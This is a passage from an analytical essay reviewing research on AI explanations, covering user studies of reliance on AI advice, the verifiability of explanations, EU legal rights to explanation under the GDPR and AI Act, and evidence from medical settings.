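The 83% is the most striking result because the one-sided explanations could not have been based on how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after seeing only the problem and the answer, and it was told to defend the answer even when it was wrong. Yet people said more often of these explanations than of any other kind that they helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. The chain of thought, the only text R1 produced while working on the problem, had the lowest rating.

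People were also more likely to accept an answer when they found its chain of thought helpful. They accepted 87% of these answers but judged only 56% of them correctly. When they found the chain of thought unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers in this second group were wrong, so people may have been right to treat a confusing chain of thought as a warning.

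Palod and colleagues write that chains of thought and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. But in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge had no way to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation, which, if true, counts in favour of explanations.

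The claim fits somewhat better with the acceptance of wrong answers, which was 58.0% with one-sided explanations and 54.2% with none. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 100 + 0.542 × 0.458 / 96) ≈ 0.071

or about 7 points, so a gap of 3.8 points is well within chance. The true effect could be anything from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. The uncertainty is probably even larger, because each person made several of the judgments. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Chains of thought and summaries did not increase the acceptance of wrong answers at all.

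Palod and colleagues also conclude that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was larger in all four groups with explanations than in the group without, and it was about the same for chains of thought as for two-sided explanations. The clearest change was that people accepted more right answers, by about 14 points, when they saw a chain of thought or a one-sided explanation. Those increases are roughly twice their standard error, which is suggestive but not strong evidence with this many comparisons.

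Two-sided explanations are still worth studying because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often, about 7 percentage points less often than people who saw only the answer. That gap could also be due to chance, and confirming a gap of that size would take about 730 judgments of wrong answers in each group. The study gives good evidence that people can feel they understand how a model reached its answer without having read anything about that process, but little evidence on whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers.

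### When more reliance looks like better judgment

Other recent studies report that explanations had benefits, but persuasion alone could account for them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received either one combined recommendation or separate advice for each type of data, with or without an explanation in words. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points for combined advice and 3.8 points for separate advice.

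However, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not significant. According to the paper, the gain does not show that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

A short calculation shows how appropriate reliance can rise anyway. Let a be the AI's accuracy, and suppose an explanation makes people follow all its advice more often by d percentage points, whether it is right or wrong. Appropriate reliance rises by a × d because people accept more right advice, and falls by (1 − a) × d because they accept more wrong advice. The overall change is

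(2a − 1) × d

If an AI is 80% accurate and people follow both its right and wrong answers 5 percentage points more often, appropriate reliance rises by 3 points even though no one has become better at judging the answers. If the AI is right only half the time, appropriate reliance doesn't change, so it was useful that Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong.

The house-price study by Röber and colleagues has the same problem. Interval counterfactuals led people to choose the AI's estimate more often, but all participants used the same model. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. The same type of explanation might have increased trust in a worse model just as much.

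Developers could instead try telling people about a system's weaknesses. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this in a preregistered study of 418 people in the UK. Participants saw 15 photographs of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a heatmap. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate it was.

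Beforehand, the researchers had given five groups different introductions. One group saw no example predictions, and the others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The last group also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction. They then measured calibration, which here means how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance on six benchmarks, such as its accuracy on the cases they had seen.

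Learning about the limitation had a small and inconsistent effect. Compared with the group that saw no examples, participants who learned about it differed significantly in the calibration of their trust ratings on three of the six benchmarks and of their accuracy estimates on four. It had no reliable effect on responses to a general trust questionnaire. Calibration also did not improve as people saw more cases, which may be because they never learned the true diagnoses.

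The five sets of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust ratings, while the introductions added about 3%. The researchers suggest that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but calibration could vary between sets even if people noticed nothing. Someone who rated every prediction at 70 would be 20 points off if the AI was 50% accurate on their cases, but only 5 points off if it was 75% accurate. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people's ratings changed much less than the AI's performance did.

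The three ratings were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so participants apparently made little distinction between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. A high rating for "trustworthiness" on such a questionnaire therefore adds very little information beyond a high rating for trust.

### Tasks in which explanations helped

The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with university students. Two used visual puzzles, and one used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

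In the first study, 27 students chose the missing picture in a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or written text.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. A second experiment, with 100 students, also found no significant benefit from explanations of these puzzles. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanation found the right answer only 16% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. However, the overall differences between the groups fell just short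 of statistical significance.

The logic questions produced a very different result. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
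| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the AI's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so persuasion alone can't account for the result. Their overall accuracy was

0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% ≈ 72.5%

which was also higher than the AI's own 60%. They still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

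These results call for caution because the groups were small and all the students had backgrounds in science or technology. With only four wrong answers, a few explanations with obvious mistakes could have made a large difference. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one of them may be a copying error. Accuracy differed between the groups by as much as 25 points, but trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a study that measured only trust could have missed the benefit.

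Quiz players also benefited from AI help in a more competitive setting. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and drafted AI systems as teammates. For some questions, the team agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before making a final choice.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where that could have happened, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%.

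Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Of the 57 features of explanations that Gor and colleagues compared, only grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both whether the AI was right and whether players chose its answer. Players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations, but quotations were not among the best predictors of whether the AI was right.

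Explanations do not deserve most of the credit. Players cited them as the reason for only 4.4% of their decisions, and cited agreement between the AI systems for 54.8%. Gor and colleagues also did not assign explanations at random, and they point out that better systems may write better explanations. The players also got better with practice. When the AI systems disagreed, teams chose the right one more often as the rounds went on, rising from 27% to 75% of the time. Unlike the people who judged skin lesions, the players could see which systems had been right.

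### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) propose a theory that fits much of this evidence. They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is correct.

Their main example is a maze. An AI states that there is a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. If the AI also highlights a path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are also hard to solve but easy to check once someone supplies a solution. For such problems, an AI that is less accurate than people can still help them, because they can quickly discard its mistakes.

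Most explanations in user studies don't show whether a prediction is correct. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists previous arrests as the main factor, the list only shows what influenced the prediction.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did in five cases, including the maze task and trivia questions, and each time, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24 cases it did not, and none of them showed a clear benefit from the explanation. In three of those 24, people with AI help outperformed both people and the AI alone, but they also did so without the explanation.

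The recent results mostly fit this pattern. A student can compare an explanation of a logic question with the text of the question, and a quiz player can see whether an explanation matches the clues. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check, and a lay person can't tell from a heatmap whether a lesion is cancer. Palod and colleagues describe a related 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while providing sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

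One weakness of the theory is that it can be hard to say in advance what people can check. Fok and Weld classify the explanations of logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study as impossible to check. Cohen and colleagues used expert explanations from that study, and students did much better with the AI's explanations of the same questions. Perhaps the AI's explanations were easier to check, but nobody measured this. If researchers decide that an explanation was checkable only after seeing that it helped, no result could disprove the theory. A better test would first measure how quickly and accurately people can check answers with each explanation, then see whether this predicts how many of the AI's errors they correct.

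Checking also has to be worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis report that people rely less on wrong advice when a mistake would be more serious, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss. A source that takes ten minutes to read may not help someone much if they have two minutes to decide.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for this purpose, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful. The highlighted path is useful even if the AI found it by a completely different method. A developer could therefore show in an excellent study that explanations helped people reject wrong answers, yet have no evidence that the explanations correctly described how the system worked. The result would support the claim that people relied on the system appropriately, but not that its decisions were explainable.

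The theory is discouraging for lenders, because a loan officer can't check a prediction that someone will default in three years. One of the studies in Fok and Weld's table also found no complementary performance when people made lending decisions with lists of important features. An explanation could still let the officer check the facts behind the prediction. If it showed that the score depended mainly on a missed payment in March, the officer could look up the payment and might find that the bank had recorded it by mistake.

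## What understanding does for people affected by a decision

A refused loan applicant may never use the lender's scoring system and has no need to trust it, but still needs understandable reasons for the refusal to decide what to do next. For people in this position, understanding may be part of an ethical requirement. This is the strongest case for treating a comprehension test as direct evidence that the requirement is met.

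### Why people may be owed reasons they understand

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of a missed payment in March. If the applicant did pay, they can ask the lender to correct the record. If the payment failed because the lender's website was down, they can argue that it shouldn't count. If the record is right and the rule is reasonable, they can apply again later. An applicant who distrusts the lender can do any of this, and has more reason to check the record.

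In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanation on this kind of ability, which she calls informed self-advocacy. People who have it can represent their interests and values to decision-makers and further them within an institution. Before a decision, people need to know the rules so they can plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules so they can object to a mistake or to the rules themselves. Without this information, people have less control over their lives, even if most decisions about them are correct.

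Another argument for giving people reasons they can understand is that it shows respect. A lender that gives no reasons, or sends a page of SHAP scores that the applicant can't read, treats the applicant only as a case to process and not as someone who can assess the reasons and answer them.

These arguments make comprehension more important than it would be if explanations were only a means to accurate decisions. They also mean that it isn't enough for most people to understand. If 80% of applicants understand a refusal letter, the other 20% are still owed reasons. The lender can't guarantee that everyone will understand, but it should find out who doesn't and offer them another way to get an explanation.

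An applicant's own understanding of a decision matters even when other people can contest it on their behalf. An applicant has to suspect that something is wrong before asking for help, and may be the only person who knows that a payment on the record belongs to someone else. Audits and legal help are worth having as well as explanations, because a regulator with access to thousands of decisions can find discrimination that nobody could see from a single refusal letter, and a consumer organisation may argue a case better than the applicant could.

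### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR gives people a legal right to some of this information. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means. Where the GDPR allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) also lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

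In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained how these rights fit together in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that judged her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold the rest.

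An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency provided nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligations. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna court that heard her case asked the CJEU what a sufficient explanation had to contain.

The CJEU's answer had several parts:

- The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to produce the result.
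- The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the organisation used. The complexity of the system is no excuse for failing to explain this.
- The national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

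The last point describes something close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. On this reading, people need to understand the information because they can't use these rights effectively without it.

The Court also compared the word "meaningful" in different language versions of the GDPR. Some emphasise usefulness or relevance, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. A comprehension test could therefore show that the information was intelligible, but not that it was the information the person needed.

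CK's case shows why the words "actually applied" matter. According to the Vienna court, there were clear signs that the agency's information was false. It showed CK as having very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. She could have understood all of the information and still not have known what to contest. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirmed this discrepancy, the agency would have to explain it.

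The ruling gives people less help in checking whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that she could verify the information. The CJEU did not adopt this recommendation as a minimum. When an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. But the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. People may therefore have to rely on an authority to check whether an explanation is true, even when they can judge for themselves whether it is clear.

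### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A lending decision may still fall outside the rule if a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among many.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases, because it applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. It gives affected persons a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.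 Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Like the EU guidelines, the article therefore covers human decisions that SHAP scores leave out. So even if participants in a study understood the scores well, the study would be weak evidence that a lender complied with the article.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although other parts of the Act were postponed. The May agreement to postpone them became law in July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delays three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum confirms in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that the Act's general application date did not change.

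However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which includes credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article but didn't. The amending regulation does not settle the question. It also exempts systems already in use when the delayed sections take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

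### Whether understanding helps people discuss fairness

To contest a decision, people have to be able to say what is wrong with it. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues studied a related ability in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 30 people to discuss the fairness of an algorithm that Austria's public employment service had planned to use.

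The algorithm estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups that would receive different support. People with high estimated chances would get less help, and those with low chances would go to a separate facility. Staff could correct the algorithm's result. Being a woman or having certain nationalities lowered the estimate, and caring responsibilities counted only for women. The service piloted the algorithm in 2018 but never put it into regular use, partly because of legal objections.

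All participants saw a flowchart that followed a fictional job-seeker, Hannah, through the process. Ten read comments on it, ten had a researcher talk them through it, and ten clicked through an interactive version. They then estimated the chances of three other job-seekers and judged whether the algorithm's decision and the employee's decision were fair. They also explained in their own words how the algorithm would treat a new case, and why it had ranked a woman with caring responsibilities below a similar man without them.

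The researchers looked for six signs of understanding in the answers, including whether people could explain the algorithm, apply what they had learned and see the matter from another perspective. Nobody showed all six, but some people showed as many as four in one answer.

Everyone could give at least a basic judgment of fairness, but people who had trouble understanding the algorithm gave much less detail. One car mechanic, who had struggled with the written explanation, called a classification fair because he "was of the same opinion". Another mechanic of about the same age, who had heard the explanation in conversation, argued that the estimate was too low and considered both the labour market and the possibility that the employee was inexperienced.

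This fits the claim that understanding helps people assess decisions, but the study can't establish it. It had no group without an explanation. The researchers also judged both understanding and the quality of the fairness discussion from the same interviews, so people who talk more easily could have done better on both. Some of the poor answers may reflect forgetting, because participants couldn't look back at the explanation during the tasks, whereas a refused applicant can usually reread a letter.

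Schmude and colleagues distinguished being able to discuss a system's fairness from the system being fair, and tested only the first. Someone who argues in detail that the algorithm is fair may be wrong, but would still show the ability the researchers were looking for.

The study also found that understanding a system is not always enough for people to judge its fairness. Some participants understood the algorithm fairly well but refused to call it fair or unfair, often because they thought those words didn't apply to something "objective". Similarly, a loan applicant may know exactly why a lender refused them but not know that the law prohibits that reason. An explanation meant to help applicants challenge a refusal should therefore include the standards the lender has to meet.

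Only five of the 30 participants were looking for work, and 22 had university degrees. Forgetting was more of a problem among people with less education. If that is also true of loan applicants, a highly educated sample will make an explanation look clearer than it is to many of the people who receive it.

### People who felt they understood less

The second study, *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), let its 24 participants choose what to ask. They had little or no experience with AI. Half considered the same employment algorithm, and half a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. Most were people who might be affected by the system they considered, such as job-seekers and retirees, or professionals who might use it.

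Each person had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question a researcher in two 15-minute periods, the second with a list of possible questions. They rated their understanding and their confidence in their decision on five-point scales, once before asking questions and once after voting.

Most people's ratings of their understanding didn't change, but six people's fell and only four people's rose. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Confidence in the decision rose for nine people, including some whose rating of their understanding did not.

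Asking questions may have shown people how much they had been missing, which would make their lower ratings more accurate. The falls therefore don't show that the answers made people understand less. Before receiving any answers, only four of the 24 had said that they did not understand their system well, and one retiree explained a high rating by saying that there was a lot about AI on television at night. The study did not test how well people actually understood their system, so it can't confirm that the lower ratings were more accurate.

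Such a fall in perceived understanding could be useful to an affected person. Someone who realises that they don't know how the system treats incomplete records can ask about it. A lender that judged its explanations by perceived understanding might reject the version that did most to help applicants notice what they didn't know.

Participants also asked about much more than the reasons for an output. They asked 18 times about the intention behind deploying the system, and some asked who would be responsible for it and how it would affect relations between job-seekers and their counsellors. One counsellor asked how a result could be corrected, and a job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal. Some people couldn't work out what to ask. Others wanted to know how the researcher would vote, or thought their opinion would make no difference. Clearer descriptions of the model would not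 have solved these problems.

### Reasons that people can use

Understanding a reason is different from being able to act on it. What an applicant needs to know also depends on what they are trying to do:

| Aim | What the applicant needs to know | What a study could test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Which data the lender used and where to report a mistake | Whether people spot a wrong entry and report it |
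| Contest the decision | The real reasons, the standards that apply and who can change the decision | Whether people make a valid objection |
| Plan what to do next | Which changes within their control would alter the result | Whether people choose a change that works |

An explanation that is useful for one aim may be useless for another. The expert in CK's case listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that could have gone into her score. If CK had learned that a man with the same record would have passed, she would have had a strong reason to contest the decision, but she couldn't have used this to plan a new application. Learning that another €300 of monthly income would have changed the result would have helped her plan one, but it wouldn't have shown that the refusal was wrong.

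If the reason is false, the people who understand it best may be the most likely to make an objection that fails.

Even a true and relevant reason does little for people who have no way to use it. The lender may give applicants only a few days to respond, or pass complaints to an employee who can't change the result. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action. A comprehension test checks whether people understand the explanation, but not whether they can go on to do either.

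The choice of participants is another weakness. Most user studies recruit the system's users or online workers, who usually judge an invented person's case, such as a loan application. They can't notice that the applicant's income is wrong unless the researchers give them the correct figure. Real applicants know their own finances, which may make them better at finding errors. But they may also be upset, short of money or afraid of annoying the lender, and so less likely to complain about the errors they find.

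### How to measure contestation

A more direct study would plant errors in decisions and count how many participants find and successfully challenge them. The lender could recruit recent credit applicants to complete a simulated application with their own details. It would refuse everyone, some correctly and others because of a planted error, such as a wrong income, someone else's debt or a rule that the lender isn't allowed to use.

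The researchers would randomly give each participant no explanation, a standard explanation, or one that also listed the data used and the applicant's rights. Participants could then accept the refusal or write an objection. Reviewers who didn't know which explanation a participant had received would decide whether to overturn the refusal. The researchers would pay participants for each wrong decision they got overturned, to give them something at stake, and the time needed to write an objection would be a realistic reason not to object. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone about the planted errors.

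The share of wrong refusals that participants overturn is

success = share noticed × share of those challenged × share of those overturned

Here are some invented results for two explanations:

| | Short explanation | Explanation with data and rights |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score | 90% | 80% |
| Errors noticed | 30% | 60% |
| Noticed errors challenged | 50% | 70% |
| Challenges that succeed | 60% | 70% |
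| **Wrong refusals overturned** | **9%** | **29%** |

People understand the short explanation better, but the other one helps them overturn about three times as many wrong refusals. The separate rates also show where people give up. If most participants noticed errors but few objected, the lender would need to make complaining easier, and rewriting the explanation would not help much.

Researchers need to include both correct and incorrect refusals because an explanation might encourage everyone to object. If people challenged both kinds equally often, the explanation would not be helping them recognise mistakes. People may also reasonably object to a correct refusal because they sincerely disagree with the rule, so researchers should read the objections as well as count them.

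The study could also give some participants a clear but false explanation. If these participants scored as well on comprehension as those given a true explanation but overturned fewer wrong refusals, the difference would show how much the false explanation had hurt their ability to get wrong refusals overturned.

Such a study would need roughly 460 wrong refusals in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 9% and 15%. The results would also depend on the reviewers. If they rejected valid objections, even an excellent explanation would score poorly, and the lender would have to retrain the reviewers or give them more authority to change decisions.

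## From study participants to systems in use

A user study shows what one group of people did with one version of a system. A developer who offers the result as evidence about a system in use assumes that other people will respond similarly under other conditions. Medicine is a good test of this assumption because researchers have run many studies with clinicians and mistakes can seriously harm patients.

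### What has to match

Study participants should resemble the people who will use the system, and the Fraunhofer catalogue applies the same rule to its test persons. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 MIT study of AI help with diagnosing skin diseases. Non-experts tended to trust the AI's advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice its mistakes. A study of dermatologists would therefore overstate the tool's safety as a phone app for patients.

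Experience within a profession also matters, but not predictably. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* includes one study in which senior doctors did better than junior ones and another that found no difference. In a third, the most experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while the least experienced did worse with them.

The task should include the situations that make the real job difficult. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used a mock-up algorithm and only cases in which its advice was correct. Anyone who followed all the advice would have got every case right, so the study can't show what clinicians would do when a real tool was wrong. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that later studies include errors.

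Stakes and time pressure are hard to reproduce in a study. Clinicians in one of the studies in the healthcare review worried about who would be liable if they followed the model and the patient did badly. Participants in an experiment don't face that risk. In a hospital, it might make doctors check the AI more carefully or make them reluctant to overrule it. Clinicians also mentioned time pressure as a reason for wanting or not wanting an explanation. An explanation that takes two minutes to read could do well in an unhurried study but go unread in an emergency department.

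The model should be the one that people will use, and this can stop being true after an update. Suppose a diagnostic tool makes 10 errors in 100 cases. Five are obvious and doctors correct them, and five are subtle and doctors miss them. Doctors also wrongly reject 4% of the tool's correct outputs. The accuracy of the doctor and the tool together is

0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 5/10 = 91.4%

The supplier then releases an update that removes four of the obvious errors. The tool's own accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but doctors now catch only one of its six remaining errors:

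0.94 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 1/6 ≈ 91.2%

The tool has improved by four percentage points, but patients are no better off. The study's finding that doctors catch half of the tool's errors is also out of date.

The explanation method has to stay the same too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists a language model's advice in different formats. Radiologists were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a format familiar from their own work. A developer who tested the step-by-step format but released the list would have tested a different product from the one in use.

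An unchanged model and method can behave differently at a new site, so a study at one site can give a misleading picture of others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* tested a 2023 system that assesses surgeons' skills from video. The researchers trained it at one hospital, used it at two others, and compared how reliable its explanations were for two groups of surgeons, who operated on prostate glands of different sizes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the explanations for one part of the assessment scored 0.54 for the first group and 0.47 for the second at the first hospital. They scored 0.63 for both groups at the second hospital. At the third, they scored lower for the first group (0.58) than for the second (0.63).

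No study matches practice exactly, but a difference matters only if it could change the result. Failures in a study are probably more likely to recur in practice than successes. If doctors misread a chart in a quiet room with plenty of time, they are unlikely to read it correctly on a busy ward.

### Clinicians and a biased model

An experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023 is still one of the largest tests of explanations with practising clinicians. As the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports, Jabbour and colleagues used cases of acute respiratory failure. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. For each case, they read about the patient, looked at a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was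 the cause.

Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of highlighted X-rays.

| Change from baseline accuracy, in percentage points | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
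|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did about 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have improved performance somewhat or slightly worsened it, but they clearly didn't reverse the decline caused by the biased model.

This happened even though the explanations highlighted the irrelevant features the model had used, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may not have realised what the highlighting meant. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A comprehension test that asked participants which part of the X-ray the model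 had used would not have revealed this problem.

The experiment differs from hospital use in some ways. Half of the AI predictions came from a biased model, and each clinician saw only three of these biased predictions. A clinician who used the same tool for months might learn to recognise its bias or stop checking its predictions.

### More recent studies of clinicians and students

The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The study described in the review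 as the most rigorous found that one type of explanation had advantages in understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.

Explanations can do more when they persuade people, for better and worse. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions, with payment that depended on their performance. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy, the overall effect is

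4.3a − 4.6(1 − a)

which is positive when a is above about 52%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations would add about 3.4 points. But if the same AI were right for only 40% of patients with a rare condition, explanations would cost those patients' doctors about one point. A hospital therefore can't apply the result without knowing how accurate the AI is for its own patients. The calculation also assumes that the two effects stay the same as errors become rarer.

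AI explanations may help users less reliably than they harm them. Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading explanations significantly reduced junior medical students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Flawed AI advice can also mislead qualified doctors with training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group's advice was free of errors, while the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into the other group's. Doctors who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic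 reasoning. Because consulting the AI was optional, the trial is closer to ordinary practice than studies in which everyone has to look at the advice. It did not compare advice with and without explanations, so it can't show whether the AI's reasons made the doctors' performance worse.

Some results are more encouraging. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of how people without medical training understand radiology reports, found cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong at first, but the person moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction. Explanations can apparently make people reconsider as well as persuade them, although this is weak evidence of how a radiologist would respond.

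Many clinician studies are too limited to settle such questions. The 82 studies in the healthcare review averaged 34.5 participants, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Of the 33 that measured understanding, 17 relied only on participants' own ratings. Just two examined reliance, which the review defines as willingness to hand control to the machine. This is narrower than the usual definition and excludes studies of whether people changed their decisions. The review still gives an important reason for the low number: most of the studies tested a prototype only once, while reliance develops with repeated use.

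### What clinicians wanted from an explanation

The study by Sporsem and colleagues shows what a single test can miss. Their tool estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians struggled to answer, even when shown mock-ups. The team then watched the clinicians at work and showed them the tool's predictions for real infants.

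With the second infant, the tool estimated the risk at 1%, while the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model's estimate was based on, so that she could compare it with her own view. The team later watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a short part of a video until they all noticed the same movement. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second window. With it, clinicians could replay the parts that the tool had flagged and judge the infant's movements for themselves.

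The graph gives clinicians something to check, though it doesn't explain how the model works. They used it even when they disagreed with the tool. For the eighth infant, the tool estimated a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment, in which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

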